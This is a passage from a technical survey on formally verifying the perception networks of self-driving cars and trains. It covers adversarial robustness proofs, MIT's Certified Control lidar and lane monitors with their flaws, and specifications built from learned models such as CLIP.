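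Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 ordinary digits. Changes of up to 0.4 made people see a different digit in 37% of cases when made by the automatic method and in 88% when made by hand.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% at this limit. It gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered images, roughly as the proof implied, but agreed with the people on only 63% of them. It agreed with the people on 12% of the 50 handmade images. Tramèr and colleagues call the proof "mathematically correct", but the network was wrong about many of the images the proof covered, because the alterations had changed their correct labels.

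Making networks more robust seems to have caused some of these errors. When automatic alterations at the 0.4 limit changed what people saw, a network with no special training agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a network designed to resist small changes.

A distance without this problem would always put two pictures of the same digit closer together than pictures of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as recognizing the digits. Given the distance and one correctly labeled picture of each digit, a program could label any new picture by finding the closest of the ten. Such a distance would therefore contain the missing definition, and a simple distance such as ℓ∞ is another heuristic specification.

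These results come from images of digits and an unusually large limit. According to work cited by Tramèr and colleagues, changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, but the limits in the table are much smaller. The correct label will rarely change at 1/255 or 2/255, so this objection is much weaker there. The objections about constant classifiers and wrong labels apply at any limit.

### One necessary property

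Researchers who verify networks can reply that they never equated robustness with correctness. Mangal and colleagues call robustness a "minimal requirement" for networks in settings where security matters. They agree that nobody can formalize what makes two pictures look alike to a person, and they treat resistance to small pixel changes as a foundation for resistance to other kinds of change. They also point out that a proof rules out every successful attack that uses changes within its limit, whereas a defense that has only withstood known attacks may fail against a new one.

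This is a good reply when ε is small. If two images look identical to everyone, they have the same correct label, so a network that labels them differently is wrong about at least one of them. A counterexample to local robustness reveals a real mistake, or at least an inconsistency under any definition of "pedestrian". A violation of the door finder's condition didn't reveal a mistake, since even a perfect door finder would violate it. A proof of robustness supports a much weaker conclusion, that the network doesn't make this kind of mistake near this image.

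A proof of this kind also covers few images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls the usual approach "data as specification" because each proof covers only the region around one reference image. In its experiments, these regions were too small to include new test images, and it proposed using conditions learned from the network's internal activity instead. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) reports that nearly all existing work still used the regions around reference images.

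Seshia and colleagues want researchers to apply small changes to the scene instead of the pixels. If the car ahead were slightly farther away or the road slightly wetter, for example, the network's answer should stay similar. Stating this formally requires a function that turns a scene description into an image, and any proof is only as realistic as that function.

The yearly contest now includes some properties of this kind. The 2025 round had 16 regular and 9 additional sets of problems, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and many of them returned in 2026. Several of the 2026 sets still ask whether a classifier keeps its label when pixel values change slightly, including one for a network with 138 million weights. Others go further:

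- For a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, the property holds if at least one of its boxes still identifies the same object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the image.
- For a classifier of indoor objects, the verifier considers the images that a camera would produce if it moved by about a hundredth of a millimeter or turned by a tiny fraction of a degree.
- For a digit classifier, a second network generates slanted versions of each digit, and the verifier checks that the classifier labels all of them correctly. The proof covers only the slanted digits that the second network can produce.

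The tools are effective within these limits. The winning program in 2026 settled 3,164 problems in the main part of the contest, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Verifiers can have bugs too, and eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample.

A new version of the contest's specification language, released in 2026, lets engineers write properties that involve several networks and more complicated arithmetic. This should help most where the inputs already have a clear meaning. For example, one long-standing set of problems concerns ACAS Xu, networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, so engineers can state directly which advice is acceptable in which situations. They don't need a reference image, because the network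 doesn't have to work out the other aircraft's position from pixels.

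## Checking lanes and obstacles with verified geometric tests, since 2019

Engineers can also leave a car's vision software unverified and put a much smaller program between it and the brakes. The smaller program checks geometric conditions that they can write down exactly, and they prove that it checks them correctly.

Researchers at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute have worked on such a scheme since 2019. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, published its specification and proofs, along with trials that exposed some of its weaknesses. (This is Daniel Jackson of MIT, not the Michael Jackson who described the zoo turnstile.)

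### Evidence instead of perception

A *monitor* is a program that can overrule a car's main software, the *controller*, when a proposed action looks dangerous. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, *sensitive* (it prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions), and *tolerant* (it doesn't brake without need).

These aims conflict if the monitor must interpret the scene itself. Suppose it uses *lidar*, a laser scanner that measures how far each beam travels before something reflects it. In a snowstorm, many beams stop at snowflakes. A monitor that brakes only when more than 10% of the beams stop short could miss a motorcycle, and a much lower limit would make it brake for snow. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles is hard to verify.

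In Certified Control, the controller interprets the sensor readings and submits a *certificate* containing a proposed action and selected readings as evidence that the action is safe. The monitor only checks the evidence, which is much easier than finding it. If the check fails, the car brakes. Each reading is supposed to carry a digital signature from the sensor, so the controller can leave readings out but can't invent them. The team measured how long signing lidar readings would take, but did not build signing into their test car.

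The lidar certificate supports driving straight on. If a beam travels 60 meters before it hits something, its path is clear of solid objects for that distance. Enough such beams, spread across the lane, rule out any large obstacle. The controller discards the readings it attributes to snow and submits a selection of the rest. *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis by Richmond (2020), describes a test in which the controller reduced a scan of more than 25,000 readings to about 70.

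### The three lidar conditions

Imagine an upright rectangle across the road at the car's stopping distance, as wide as the lane and about as tall as a vehicle. The monitor calculates where each submitted beam crosses this rectangle. The crossing points form roughly horizontal rows, because the lidar scans in rows. The monitor then checks three conditions:

- *Distance*: every reading is at least as far away as the stopping distance.
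- *Spread*: each row extends from the left edge of the lane to the right edge, and the rows extend from the top of the rectangle to the bottom.
- *Density*: neighboring points in a row are no farther apart than a set limit, and neither are neighboring rows. Each point is also close to the height that the certificate states for its row.

None of these conditions refers to snow, cars or pedestrians. Richmond explains how they stop a faulty controller from hiding a mailbox. If the controller includes any reading from the mailbox, the distance check fails. If it leaves out all the mailbox readings, the density check fails because there is a hole in the rows. If it submits only the part of the lane beside the mailbox, the spread check fails.

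The designers have to set the limits, because a controller that could set the permitted spacing could get almost anything accepted. Richmond hard-coded the stopping distance and the lane size.

### The code meets the specification

Jackson and colleagues give two proofs, one for each of the first two steps in the argument from program to task. The first shows that the monitor's code checks exactly the three conditions.

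They wrote this proof by hand in Hoare's style. The code loops through the rows and points, keeping a running true-or-false result. For each loop, they state what the result means so far, for example that every point up to this one is far enough away. They also show that each loop ends, which Hoare's original rules could not establish. The code follows the specification so closely that they call the verification "nearly trivial".

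The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller has 2,162. Most of the difference comes from two general-purpose libraries, which account for 2,064 of the controller's lines. The team wrote only 98 lines to produce the certificate. The library code still belongs in the comparison, because someone verifying the controller would have to deal with it too.

An earlier monitor had 82 lines of code, according to a draft by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, also titled *Certified Control*. The team shortened it by making the controller sort the readings and supply the height of each row. The hand proof covers the shorter version, but the test car ran the earlier one.

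### The specification implies the requirement

The second proof is about the road, where no obstacle closer than the stopping distance may be both wider than the permitted horizontal spacing and taller than the permitted vertical spacing plus the permitted deviation from a row's height.

The proof relies on what Jackson and colleagues call the *line segment lemma*, which concerns a row of points between a left edge and a right edge, with a permitted spacing δ. If the first point is within δ of the left edge, the last point is within δ of the right edge, and neighboring points are at most δ apart, then every segment longer than δ between the edges contains at least one of the points.

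To prove this, suppose that some segment longer than δ contains none of them.

1. Each point then lies either to the left of the segment or to its right.
2. The first point lies to the left. It is at most δ beyond the left edge, and the segment's right end is farther from that edge than δ.
3. The last point lies to the right, for the same reason in reverse.
4. Somewhere in the row, therefore, a point to the left of the segment comes just before a point to its right. These neighbors are farther apart than the segment is long, so they are more than δ apart, which the density condition forbids.

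A proof of this kind covers any number of points. As an extra check, the team ran Z3, an automatic theorem prover, on the lemma for every number of points from 3 to 99.

The rest of the argument is that if a large enough obstacle stood closer than the stopping distance, one of the submitted beams would have hit it and returned a shorter reading. This depends on the domain assumption that a beam stops at the first solid thing in its path. Richmond's security analysis, for instance, excludes an attacker who puts reflective surfaces on the road to make beams bounce.

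Z3 checked only the lemma, which is about a single line. People made the argument for the whole rectangle themselves, and it contains two mistakes. The smaller one is that the height requirement counts the allowed deviation once when it should count it twice. Suppose two rows have stated heights 20 cm apart and each point may deviate by 2 cm. According to the requirement, an obstacle taller than 22 cm cannot fit between them. But if the upper row is 2 cm too high and the lower row is 2 cm too low, the gap is 24 cm, and a 23 cm obstacle fits.

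The other mistake is more serious. A certificate contains a list of rows and a separate list of row heights, but the printed specification doesn't require the two lists to have the same length. Suppose a faulty controller submits no rows of lidar readings and two heights, the top and bottom of the rectangle. With no rows, no reading can be too close and no row can have a gap. The heights extend from top to bottom, as the spread condition requires. The monitor doesn't detect that they are far apart, because it uses the number of rows to decide how many heights to compare. It therefore accepts a certificate that contains no evidence, even if the car is heading for a wall.

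The designers clearly intended one height per row, and a single comparison of the two lengths would fix the problem. The earlier monitor did not rely on a list of heights from the controller, so the change that made the code easier to verify seems to have introduced this loophole. The first proof is still correct, because the code does what the specification requires.

### Obstacles that fit between the points

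Suppose the designers have fixed these mistakes, the stopping distance is 40 meters, and the permitted spacing is 20 cm in both directions, with no deviation within rows. The sizes below are invented, and each obstacle stands just inside the stopping distance.

| Obstacle | Width | Height | Does an accepted certificate rule it out? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Parked car | 180 cm | 150 cm | Yes |
| Rock | 30 cm | 40 cm | Yes |
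| Paper bag | 30 cm | 40 cm | Yes |
| Pole | 15 cm | 250 cm | No, too narrow |
| Parking barrier arm | 300 cm | 10 cm | No, too thin |

Even if the lidar hits the pole many times, the controller may mistake those readings for snow and leave them out. The remaining points can still be 20 cm apart, with the pole between them. The monitor has to allow gaps of this size so that the controller can remove real snowflakes.

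The pole blocks more of the imaginary rectangle as the car approaches. At 30 meters, it blocks 15 × 40/30 = 20 cm. Any closer, the gap is too wide and the monitor brakes. This may be too late, because a car that needs 40 meters to stop from 20 meters per second is still moving at 10 meters per second after braking for 30 meters.

An obstacle can also be wide and tall overall and still go undetected. A thin plank leaning across the lane contains no upright square 20 cm on a side, so it may fall between the lidar points. Richmond sketches a worse case, a large staircase-shaped obstacle whose steps fall between the lidar's rows.

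With the spacing between lidar readings that Richmond considered for a real car, the test can rule out obstacles as narrow as 3.5 cm at 3.7 meters. At 96 meters, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour, it can rule out only obstacles at least 90 cm wide, which includes a car but not a motorcycle. Designers can reduce the horizontal spacing by requiring more readings, but not the vertical spacing, because this lidar has only 16 rows. A barrier arm may fall between two of them.

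The monitor also treats the rock and the paper bag alike. If the controller leaves out the readings from either, the certificate has the same gap and the car brakes. Like Salay and Czarnecki's requirement about obstacles, the lidar conditions cover things a car could safely hit. The monitor can also miss a hazard, because a shower of small stones may look like snow.

In *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars*, the first paper on the scheme, Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues describe another way correct readings can mislead. If a trailer ahead carries a pile of pipes, some beams may pass through the pipes and make the road seem clear farther ahead than it is. Requiring more readings would make this less likely.

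In simple physical trials, the team dropped paper confetti in front of a one-tenth-scale car to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate. The team then made the controller also filter out plastic cables, which stood for fallen branches. This left gaps that were too wide, so the monitor correctly rejected the certificate.

### Parallel lines twelve feet apart

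The first paper expressed doubt that this scheme could work with cameras, because no selection of pixels would be convincing evidence about the scene. The team still tried it for lane lines but did not formally verify the monitor, so everything known about it comes from tests and reading its design.

The controller submits a camera image and two curves that are supposed to mark the edges of the lane as seen from above. It also submits a *transformation matrix*, a small table of numbers used to convert positions in that view to positions in the image.

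In the first test, which is geometric, the monitor measures the distance from points on the left curve straight across to the right curve. This distance has to stay nearly constant, as it does between parallel curves, and its average has to be close to the legal lane width, which is 12 feet on an American freeway. Curves that are 12 feet apart near the car but 8 feet apart farther ahead fail the test. This error can be hard to see in the camera image because perspective makes correct lane lines converge too.

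Parallel curves 12 feet apart could be anywhere, so the second test compares them with the image:

1. The monitor marks the pixels that are bright or lie on a sharp change in brightness.
2. It uses the matrix to draw each curve as it should appear in the image.
3. It turns the drawn curve into a filter, with positive weights along the curve and negative weights beside it, so that only a thin line of the same shape gives a high score.
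4. It slides the filter over the marked pixels. The best score has to exceed a threshold and occur where the controller said the line was.

Together the tests are a heuristic specification of a lane. Passing them is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a lane. A lane that widens at an exit fails the first test, and old lines that a road crew failed to remove may pass because they are parallel, well spaced and clearly visible. The monitor also relies on the matrix being correct. If it is wrong, two curves that look right from above could match marks in the image that do not border a lane.

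The team ran the monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system that finds lanes with a neural network. The recordings included city streets and a rainy night. The monitor caught several wrong lane lines, and openpilot corrected them all within a few seconds. Jackson and colleagues say the monitor was correct in most cases, but they give no error rates and say the experiments were not exhaustive. In tests with the small car, they put extra pieces of tape on the floor to cause errors in a simple lane finder, and the monitor rejected the wrong lines every time.

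The test rejected some good lanes at traffic lights because other cars hid the lines. It rejected others because one line was so faded that its score fell below the threshold. In a moving car, such a rejection would trigger unnecessary braking. The team suggested that later versions could handle hidden lines better by combining evidence from several images. For faded lines, they suggested adjusting the thresholds to the image, and added that self-driving cars might need better road markings. Repainting the road would be an unusual fix because it changes the road to satisfy the domain assumption.

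### The barrier and the raised tape

A more dangerous failure was mistaking some other clearly visible line for a lane line. Some Tesla cars had swerved toward concrete barriers, apparently because their software mistook a bright band of sunlight along the barrier for the edge of a lane. Jackson and colleagues took one such image from an online video and found that their geometric test rejected the inferred lines. But a band of sunlight parallel to the real line and 12 feet from it would pass both tests.

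The researchers realized that neither test used the obvious fact that lane lines lie on the ground, so they added a third condition. The controller also has to submit lidar readings from the lane lines, and the monitor checks that these readings lie close to the plane of the road.

To test this, they put one strip of tape on the floor and raised another on a table and the backs of some laptops. From the camera's position, the two strips looked like an ordinary lane. With the new condition, the monitor rejected the certificate because the readings from the raised strip were not on the ground.

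But the monitor now needed the position of the ground, and in this trial it relied on the controller's estimate. The controller repeatedly picked three lidar readings at random and calculated the plane through them. Among the planes that were low and nearly level, it selected the one with the most readings within 10 cm. This method assumes that the road is flat, and it is slow, with some runs taking more than 20 seconds. Since a wrong plane could make the monitor accept a line on a barrier, the car's safety now also depended on the plane finder working correctly.

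Richmond addressed this with another certificate, for the ground. The controller must submit readings from the lidar's lowest row, which normally hits the road near the car, and a dense patch of readings from elsewhere on the same plane. The monitor checks that all of them lie on the plane and that the plane is low and nearly level. The ground check was not ready for the trial with the raised tape. Richmond later tested it on a single lidar scan, and the monitor accepted a correct certificate and rejected two faulty ones.

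Richmond also found a counterexample in which a truck ahead carries a slanted billboard in line with the readings from the lowest row, so that a plane through the billboard would pass. Richmond therefore suggested that the monitor in a production car should reject a ground plane very different from earlier ones. This would catch a billboard that appears suddenly, but the monitor would have to store earlier planes, and the first of them would have to be right.

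Each new condition in this series excluded a real mistake but relied on a fact that the monitor could not observe directly, such as the position of the ground, so it needed further evidence or another assumption. Sugihara found an exact condition for drawings of polyhedra, but no such condition is in prospect for lanes. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the camera certificate is "inherently less trustworthy" than the lidar one because lane markings are a social convention.

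### A weaker property, but a credible one

Jackson and colleagues say of the paper bag, the thin pole and similar cases that "none of these limitations affect the credibility of the safety property". In their view, the limitations only weaken the property. The monitor still guarantees the conditions it checks, but what those conditions imply about the road remains in doubt.

This is a good defense of the lidar monitor's design. Omitting thin poles does not make a guarantee about obstacles wider and taller than 20 cm less reliable. Engineers can also see from the guarantee what else they need, such as another sensor that can detect poles. Geometry connects the specification to a requirement about the world, as it does in the contracts for estimating an object's position.

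But the property is credible only if the conditions imply it, and the empty certificate shows that the printed conditions do not. Jackson and colleagues question this step when they say that the limitations concern what the conditions imply about the road. A credible property can also be too weak to be useful. Even a good proof that rules out cars but not motorcycles is not enough for a car on a highway at 70 miles per hour.

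The reply works least well for lane lines. A future proof could show that the monitor accepts only parallel curves that have the right spacing and match bright marks on the ground. But no lemma shows that such curves mark the lane. Engineers would have to test the monitor on many roads to estimate how often it accepts curves that don't, as they would with an unverified lane detector.

### Follow-up work, from bicycles to railway signals

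Most later work on the scheme has consisted of tests rather than proofs. In *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception*, Wang (2020) tried the monitors on the small car and in simulation, in what Wang calls "simple scenarios". Chow (2021), in *Certified Control in autonomous vehicles with visual lane finding and LiDAR*, added more examples in which the monitors detected unsafe situations. According to the project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*, the team was concentrating on lidar by 2022, partly because each lidar reading, unlike a single pixel, gives some physical information about the world.

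Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, extended the lidar certificate to moving objects. The controller sorts the readings into objects, and the monitor checks five conditions:

- Readings from one object are close together.
- They move at similar velocities.
- Every cell of a grid in front of the car contains a reading.
- Readings labeled as ground are at ground level.
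- No object is within the distance the car needs to stop, given both speeds.

The first two conditions are meant to catch a controller that merges two objects, such as a pedestrian and a car. In a simulation of a bicycle crossing the road, based on the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, the monitor detected that the bicycle was too close. Guajardo and colleagues report no formal proof for these conditions. They note that the monitor cannot detect when the controller splits one object into several, and that it does not yet account for noisy or missing readings.

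The grid condition also gives a weaker guarantee than the old limit on gaps. Even if every 20 cm cell contains a reading, two readings at the far edges of neighboring cells can be almost 40 cm apart. Richmond had pointed out a similar problem with a grid of circles.

*Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025) adapted the scheme to trains. A neural network finds three kinds of signal in a freight yard, and a small program checks each detection. The signals look alike except for their angle, so the checker looks for two separate shapes of similar size and angle, tilted at about 0 degrees for "stop" and at 45 or 90 degrees for the two signals that permit movement. Roßbach and Leuschel acknowledge that some images of other things also meet this definition. They had not yet verified the checker but expected this to be easy.

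The checker was tested on artificial images, made by pasting signals onto photographs taken from trains. It reduced the smallest network's false detections from 17,440 to 1, while recall fell only from 71% to 66%.

An earlier study had shown that such a checker could make a train less safe. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, connected a real detection network and the checker to a simulated train. They had previously verified the train's steering logic assuming perfect perception. They also gave the train a *safety shield*, which used a map of the signals to ignore detections in the wrong places and to stop the train if no signal was detected where there should be one.

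The table shows the results of 500 simulated runs of each version. A run counted as safe if no situation arose in which an accident might happen.

| With the safety shield | False detections | Correct detections | Safe runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the checker | 20,611 | 9,155 | 82.8% |
| With the checker | 0 | 2,094 | 63.0% |

The checker removed every false detection, as intended, but it also rejected many correct ones. The dangerous cases began when the train correctly detected a signal that permitted movement, and the signal then changed to "stop". If the checker rejected the new detection, the train kept moving. The shield did not prevent this because the train had already detected a signal in the expected place.

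The number of safe runs alone would also have been a poor measure. With neither the checker nor the shield, all 500 runs were safe, because the network repeatedly detected stop signals that weren't there and the train never got far enough for a real one to come into view.

Gruteser and colleagues found that the checker rejected more genuine stop signals than expected. If the checker in the simulation used the definition that Roßbach and Leuschel later published, its rule for angles may explain this. The rule requires the angles of the two shapes to agree within 20%. This allows a difference of about 18 degrees for the signal at 90 degrees, but almost none for a stop signal, which is at about 0 degrees. If one shape is at 2 degrees and the other at 3, a checker that meets its specification must reject the stop signal.

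## Using a learned model as the specification, 2019 to 2026

The train-signal checker relied on a hand-written rule about angles that was too strict for stop signals. A neural network can recognize a signal without such a rule because it learns from examples. Since 2019, several groups have used learned models in their specifications. They replace the missing definition with a model that can already tell pedestrians or stop signs from other things, then prove properties of a different network relative to that model.

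A proof that uses a learned model as its specification can refer to stop signs or wheels, which nobody has managed to define in terms of pixels. But it depends on a new domain assumption, that the model identifies them correctly.

### A simulator that defines "pedestrian"

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the simulators with which car makers produce artificial camera images. A simulator need not be a learned model. It is a function g that takes a scene description s, including details like the weather and the positions of pedestrians, and returns an image g(s). For a simulated image, s already contains the position of every pedestrian.

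If p is the perception network and ε is a small permitted error, the property to prove is

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every scene s.

The network has to recover the scene description from the image. Engineers can limit this requirement to the entries that matter, such as the pedestrians' positions. A proof would cover every scene the simulator can produce, including those it has never rendered.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that different scenes can produce the same image without causing a problem, but this is true only if the scenes are nearly alike. If a truck hides a pedestrian, the image is the same as if nobody were there, so no network can give the right answer for both scenes. Engineers have to exclude hidden pedestrians, so they must decide how much of a person has to be visible.

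The proof is also weak evidence about real roads unless the simulated images are realistic and varied enough, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge. If every simulated pedestrian walks upright, the property does not cover people in wheelchairs.

The paper's test case was a toy problem in which obstacles were single white pixels in a small black-and-white image. The network had to order a change of direction if any obstacle was in the bottom half, a condition that already has an exact definition over pixels. The paper announced a proof for this network but postponed the results to a later version. It also left for later the hard job of translating a real simulator into logic.

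### A detector attached to the network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point a car should drive to. They wanted to prove that it never steers the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. The output condition, steering far to the left, is a set of inequalities. For the input condition, that the road bends to the right, they proposed training a small detector on images labeled by people.

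The detector takes its input from one of the last layers of the network under test, not from the image. The verifier can therefore skip all the earlier layers and check whether any values in that layer make the detector report a right bend while the network's output goes far left. Allowing every conceivable value would be too cautious, so the researchers considered only the ranges that occurred on the training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 highway. The proof doesn't apply outside those ranges, so the car needs a monitor that warns when a value leaves its range.

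Under these restrictions, they proved the property. They could not prove that the network never steers straight ahead in a right bend, and suspected that the network itself was the reason. For some conditions, they could not build a useful detector. A detector for vehicles in adjacent lanes performed little better than chance, probably because the network's earlier layers discard information irrelevant to its output.

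The proof assumes what Cheng and colleagues call "perfect generalization", meaning that the detector is right about every image, not just the training images. This assumption is especially doubtful for a detector that relies on the network's own values. Suppose the road bends right, but glare makes the early layers produce values typical of a left bend. The network then steers left. The detector gets the same values and reports no right bend, so the proof doesn't cover this image.

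Cheng and colleagues also considered imperfect detectors. Let γ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the detector misses it. If the detector's training images are safe, the proof supports a guarantee with probability 1 − γ. People can estimate γ, but the guarantee is easy to misread because its probability is taken over all images, including those without a right bend. Suppose right bends appear in 1% of images and the detector misses 2% of those. Then γ is 0.02% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.98%, yet the network might steer the wrong way in 2% of the images that show a right bend.

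### A learned image generator

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, replaced the simulator with a neural network, which a verifier can analyze like any other. Their task was to estimate a car's distance from a lane line. Two numbers describe the scene: the distance d and the car's angle θ to the line. From 10,000 simulator images labeled with these numbers, a generator G learned to draw the image for any given pair. The researchers connected G to the distance network P and asked whether

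|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 meters

for every d and θ in a certain range. The combined network has two inputs instead of 256 pixels, which makes verification much easier.

The networks were still small. The images were 16 pixels square, G had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and P had one. The researchers divided the range into 400 cells. The verifier proved the property in 218 of them, found a counterexample in 56 and reached no conclusion in 126, using 208 hours of computing in total. Each counterexample consists of a distance and an angle, so engineers can see where the car would be when the network fails.

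Serrano and colleagues describe this as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", where the decoder is G. A proved cell covers infinitely many images, but only one for each combination of distance and angle. A real camera in the same position records a slightly different image each time because of shadows, worn paint and noise, and probably none exactly matches the one G generates. To apply the proof to a photograph, engineers would also have to show that the photograph is close to G's image and that P's output is nearly the same for both, which is a form of local robustness.

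A second experiment added one kind of variation, a break in the line, controlled by a third number. Even with a half-meter tolerance, the verifier proved only 89 of 242 cells.

G and P were also trained on the same 10,000 images, so if these lack some kind of road, neither network was trained on it. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise trained their generator on the images used to train the network they were verifying. The proof then covers mainly the kinds of situations in the network's training images.

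### A second network as the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, used a recognizer instead of a generator. Let f be a network that drives a car and g a "specification network" that recognizes stop signs. For every image x, they require that

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

The verifier turns each neuron in both networks into an equation, then searches for an image for which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "brake".

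The stop-sign formula was only an illustration. In the experiments, the network f named the type of traffic sign and the network g recognized a single type. The property to be proved was that f gives that type whenever g answers "yes". The images were 16 pixels square. Each f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and each g had three of 5. The verifier proved the property for all the traffic-sign networks. For handwritten digits, with layers of 10 neurons, it found counterexamples in every case except one, on which it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the traffic-sign images explains the difference.

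These proofs cover every possible image of the given size, including random noise. But if g never outputs "yes", the property holds for any f. A proof is therefore worth little until somebody has tested g on real signs.

Methods that rely on solvers in this way also cannot handle large images and networks, according to *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), which proposes a faster method based on approximate bounds.

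### When g misses 2% of stop signs

Suppose engineers have proved the stop-sign formula for every image, and g misses 2% of real stop signs. If the car approaches 10,000 stop signs, g recognizes 9,800 of them, and f provably brakes for all of those. The formula holds for the other 200 whether or not f brakes.

| Share of the 200 signs that f also misses | Signs the car fails to brake for | Share of all 10,000 signs |
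|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 180 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 200 | 2% |

The same proof is compatible with every row. It does limit how often f can fail, because f fails to brake for a sign only if g missed that sign too. So f can miss at most 2% of signs. The limit rises when g does worse. If g misses 30% of signs in a snowstorm, f could also miss up to 30% and the proof would still hold.

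The training data largely determines which row is right. Suppose most of the 200 signs are half covered in snow. If f learned from photographs of snowy roads, it may recognize nearly all of them, but if f and g both learned from the same summer photographs, f will probably miss most of them. Xie and colleagues therefore call it crucial to train g on a different data set, preferably with a different network design. This helps, but both data sets can have the same gap if nobody took photographs in a snowstorm for either one.

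A verified f also acts on g's false alarms. If g reports a stop sign in 10 out of 10,000 images without one, f provably brakes for all ten. A network that correctly kept driving would fail verification, just as a perfect door finder would have failed against the shape condition.

The main gain is that the specification gap becomes an error rate. If g misses 200 of 10,000 photographed stop signs, engineers can conclude that it misses about 2% of signs like these, give or take 0.3 percentage points. They could also measure the door finder's condition this way, but it missed 20% of doors, and most of its reports were wrong. A learned model can be accurate enough to make the resulting guarantee useful.

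The engineers could instead test f directly on the same 10,000 photographs. That would measure f's own miss rate, which is at most g's. For a single network and ordinary signs, the proof adds little to this test. The proof is more useful when many networks share one g, because the engineers can measure g once and then only need a new proof for each new f. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks. The proof also covers images that nobody has photographed, including signs an attacker has altered, as long as g still recognizes them.

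### Concepts from a vision-language model

Training a separate g for every concept requires many labeled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead used CLIP, a model trained on many captioned images. CLIP turns an image or a caption into a list of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. If a caption fits an image, their arrows point in similar directions. To get an arrow for "metallic", the researchers averaged the arrows for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

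They could then write conditions such as "if the classifier labels an image 'truck', the image is closer to 'wheels' than to 'ears'". They wrote 522 such comparisons for a ResNet18 classifier that correctly classified 96.7% of test photographs in ten classes. Most of the comparisons for trucks and cars usually held on test photographs.

CLIP itself is too complex to include in the proof, so the researchers fitted a linear formula that converts ResNet18's internal values into CLIP's. The formula accounted for about 79% of the variation. ResNet18 mistook a plane for a ship in one photograph. CLIP recognized the plane, but ResNet18's converted values still indicated a ship. The specification can therefore repeat the classifier's mistake, as with the detector attached to Audi's network.

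The verifier analyzed only the classifier's last layer, over boxes of internal values that had occurred for images of one class. The analysis took seconds, but Mangal and colleagues found that the properties hold only in small regions. Three of the boxes for trucks and cars satisfied every condition, but each contained only one valid input.

Even a proof over a large region would not show that the classifier's answers are correct. The condition about wheels and ears concerns whether an answer has a sensible basis, and a wrong answer can have one. For example, a classifier that calls a bus a truck satisfies the condition.

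### Requirements in ordinary language

Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, let users state a requirement in English, such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." Their system works on one photograph at a time:

1. A large language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the action ("occlude").
2. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from descriptions, draws a box around the beak.
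3. The user approves or rejects the box.
4. The system writes a local robustness property in which only the pixels in the box may change, and an ordinary verifier checks it.

The researchers tested the system on a classifier of 200 bird species. The language models identified the object correctly in 85% to 98% of cases and the action in 95% to 98%. Finding the object in the photograph was harder, and the best single setting succeeded in only 55% of cases. In 83% of cases, at least one of the four settings succeeded, but achieving that rate in practice would require someone to pick out the right box.

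The approval step lets a person catch the learned model's mistakes before the proof depends on them. But the user approves only the box, and the translation can lose part of the requirement elsewhere. The English sentence requires a correct classification, while the formal property requires only that the label stay the same. The bird classifier is right about 75% of the time, so for many photographs a valid proof would show that it keeps giving the wrong species when the beak is hidden. The language model also has to choose from nine actions. One of its instructions translates "even if the cars are not clear" as adding noise, although fog or a dirty lens would make cars unclear in other ways.

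### Joining the two kinds of proof

A proof about a network is only part of the argument that a car is safe, because ordinary code surrounds the network. Engineers can prove, for example, that a control program stops a car before it reaches a stop sign. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) points out that such a proof assumes the sign's position is known, whereas a real car has to find it from its sensors.

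Combining the proofs is difficult even without images. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, describe an "embedding gap" between the surrounding program, which works with quantities such as meters, and the network, which works with rescaled numbers that have no units. In their example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a crosswind, using its last two position readings. They prove that the car stays on the road if the wind changes slowly enough and each reading is off by at most 0.25. The argument has three parts:

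1. In Agda, a system for writing and checking proofs, they show that the car is safe with any controller that meets a certain condition. If the current reading a and the previous reading b are both within 3.25 meters of the road's center, the change in velocity v must satisfy |v + 2a − b| < 1.25.
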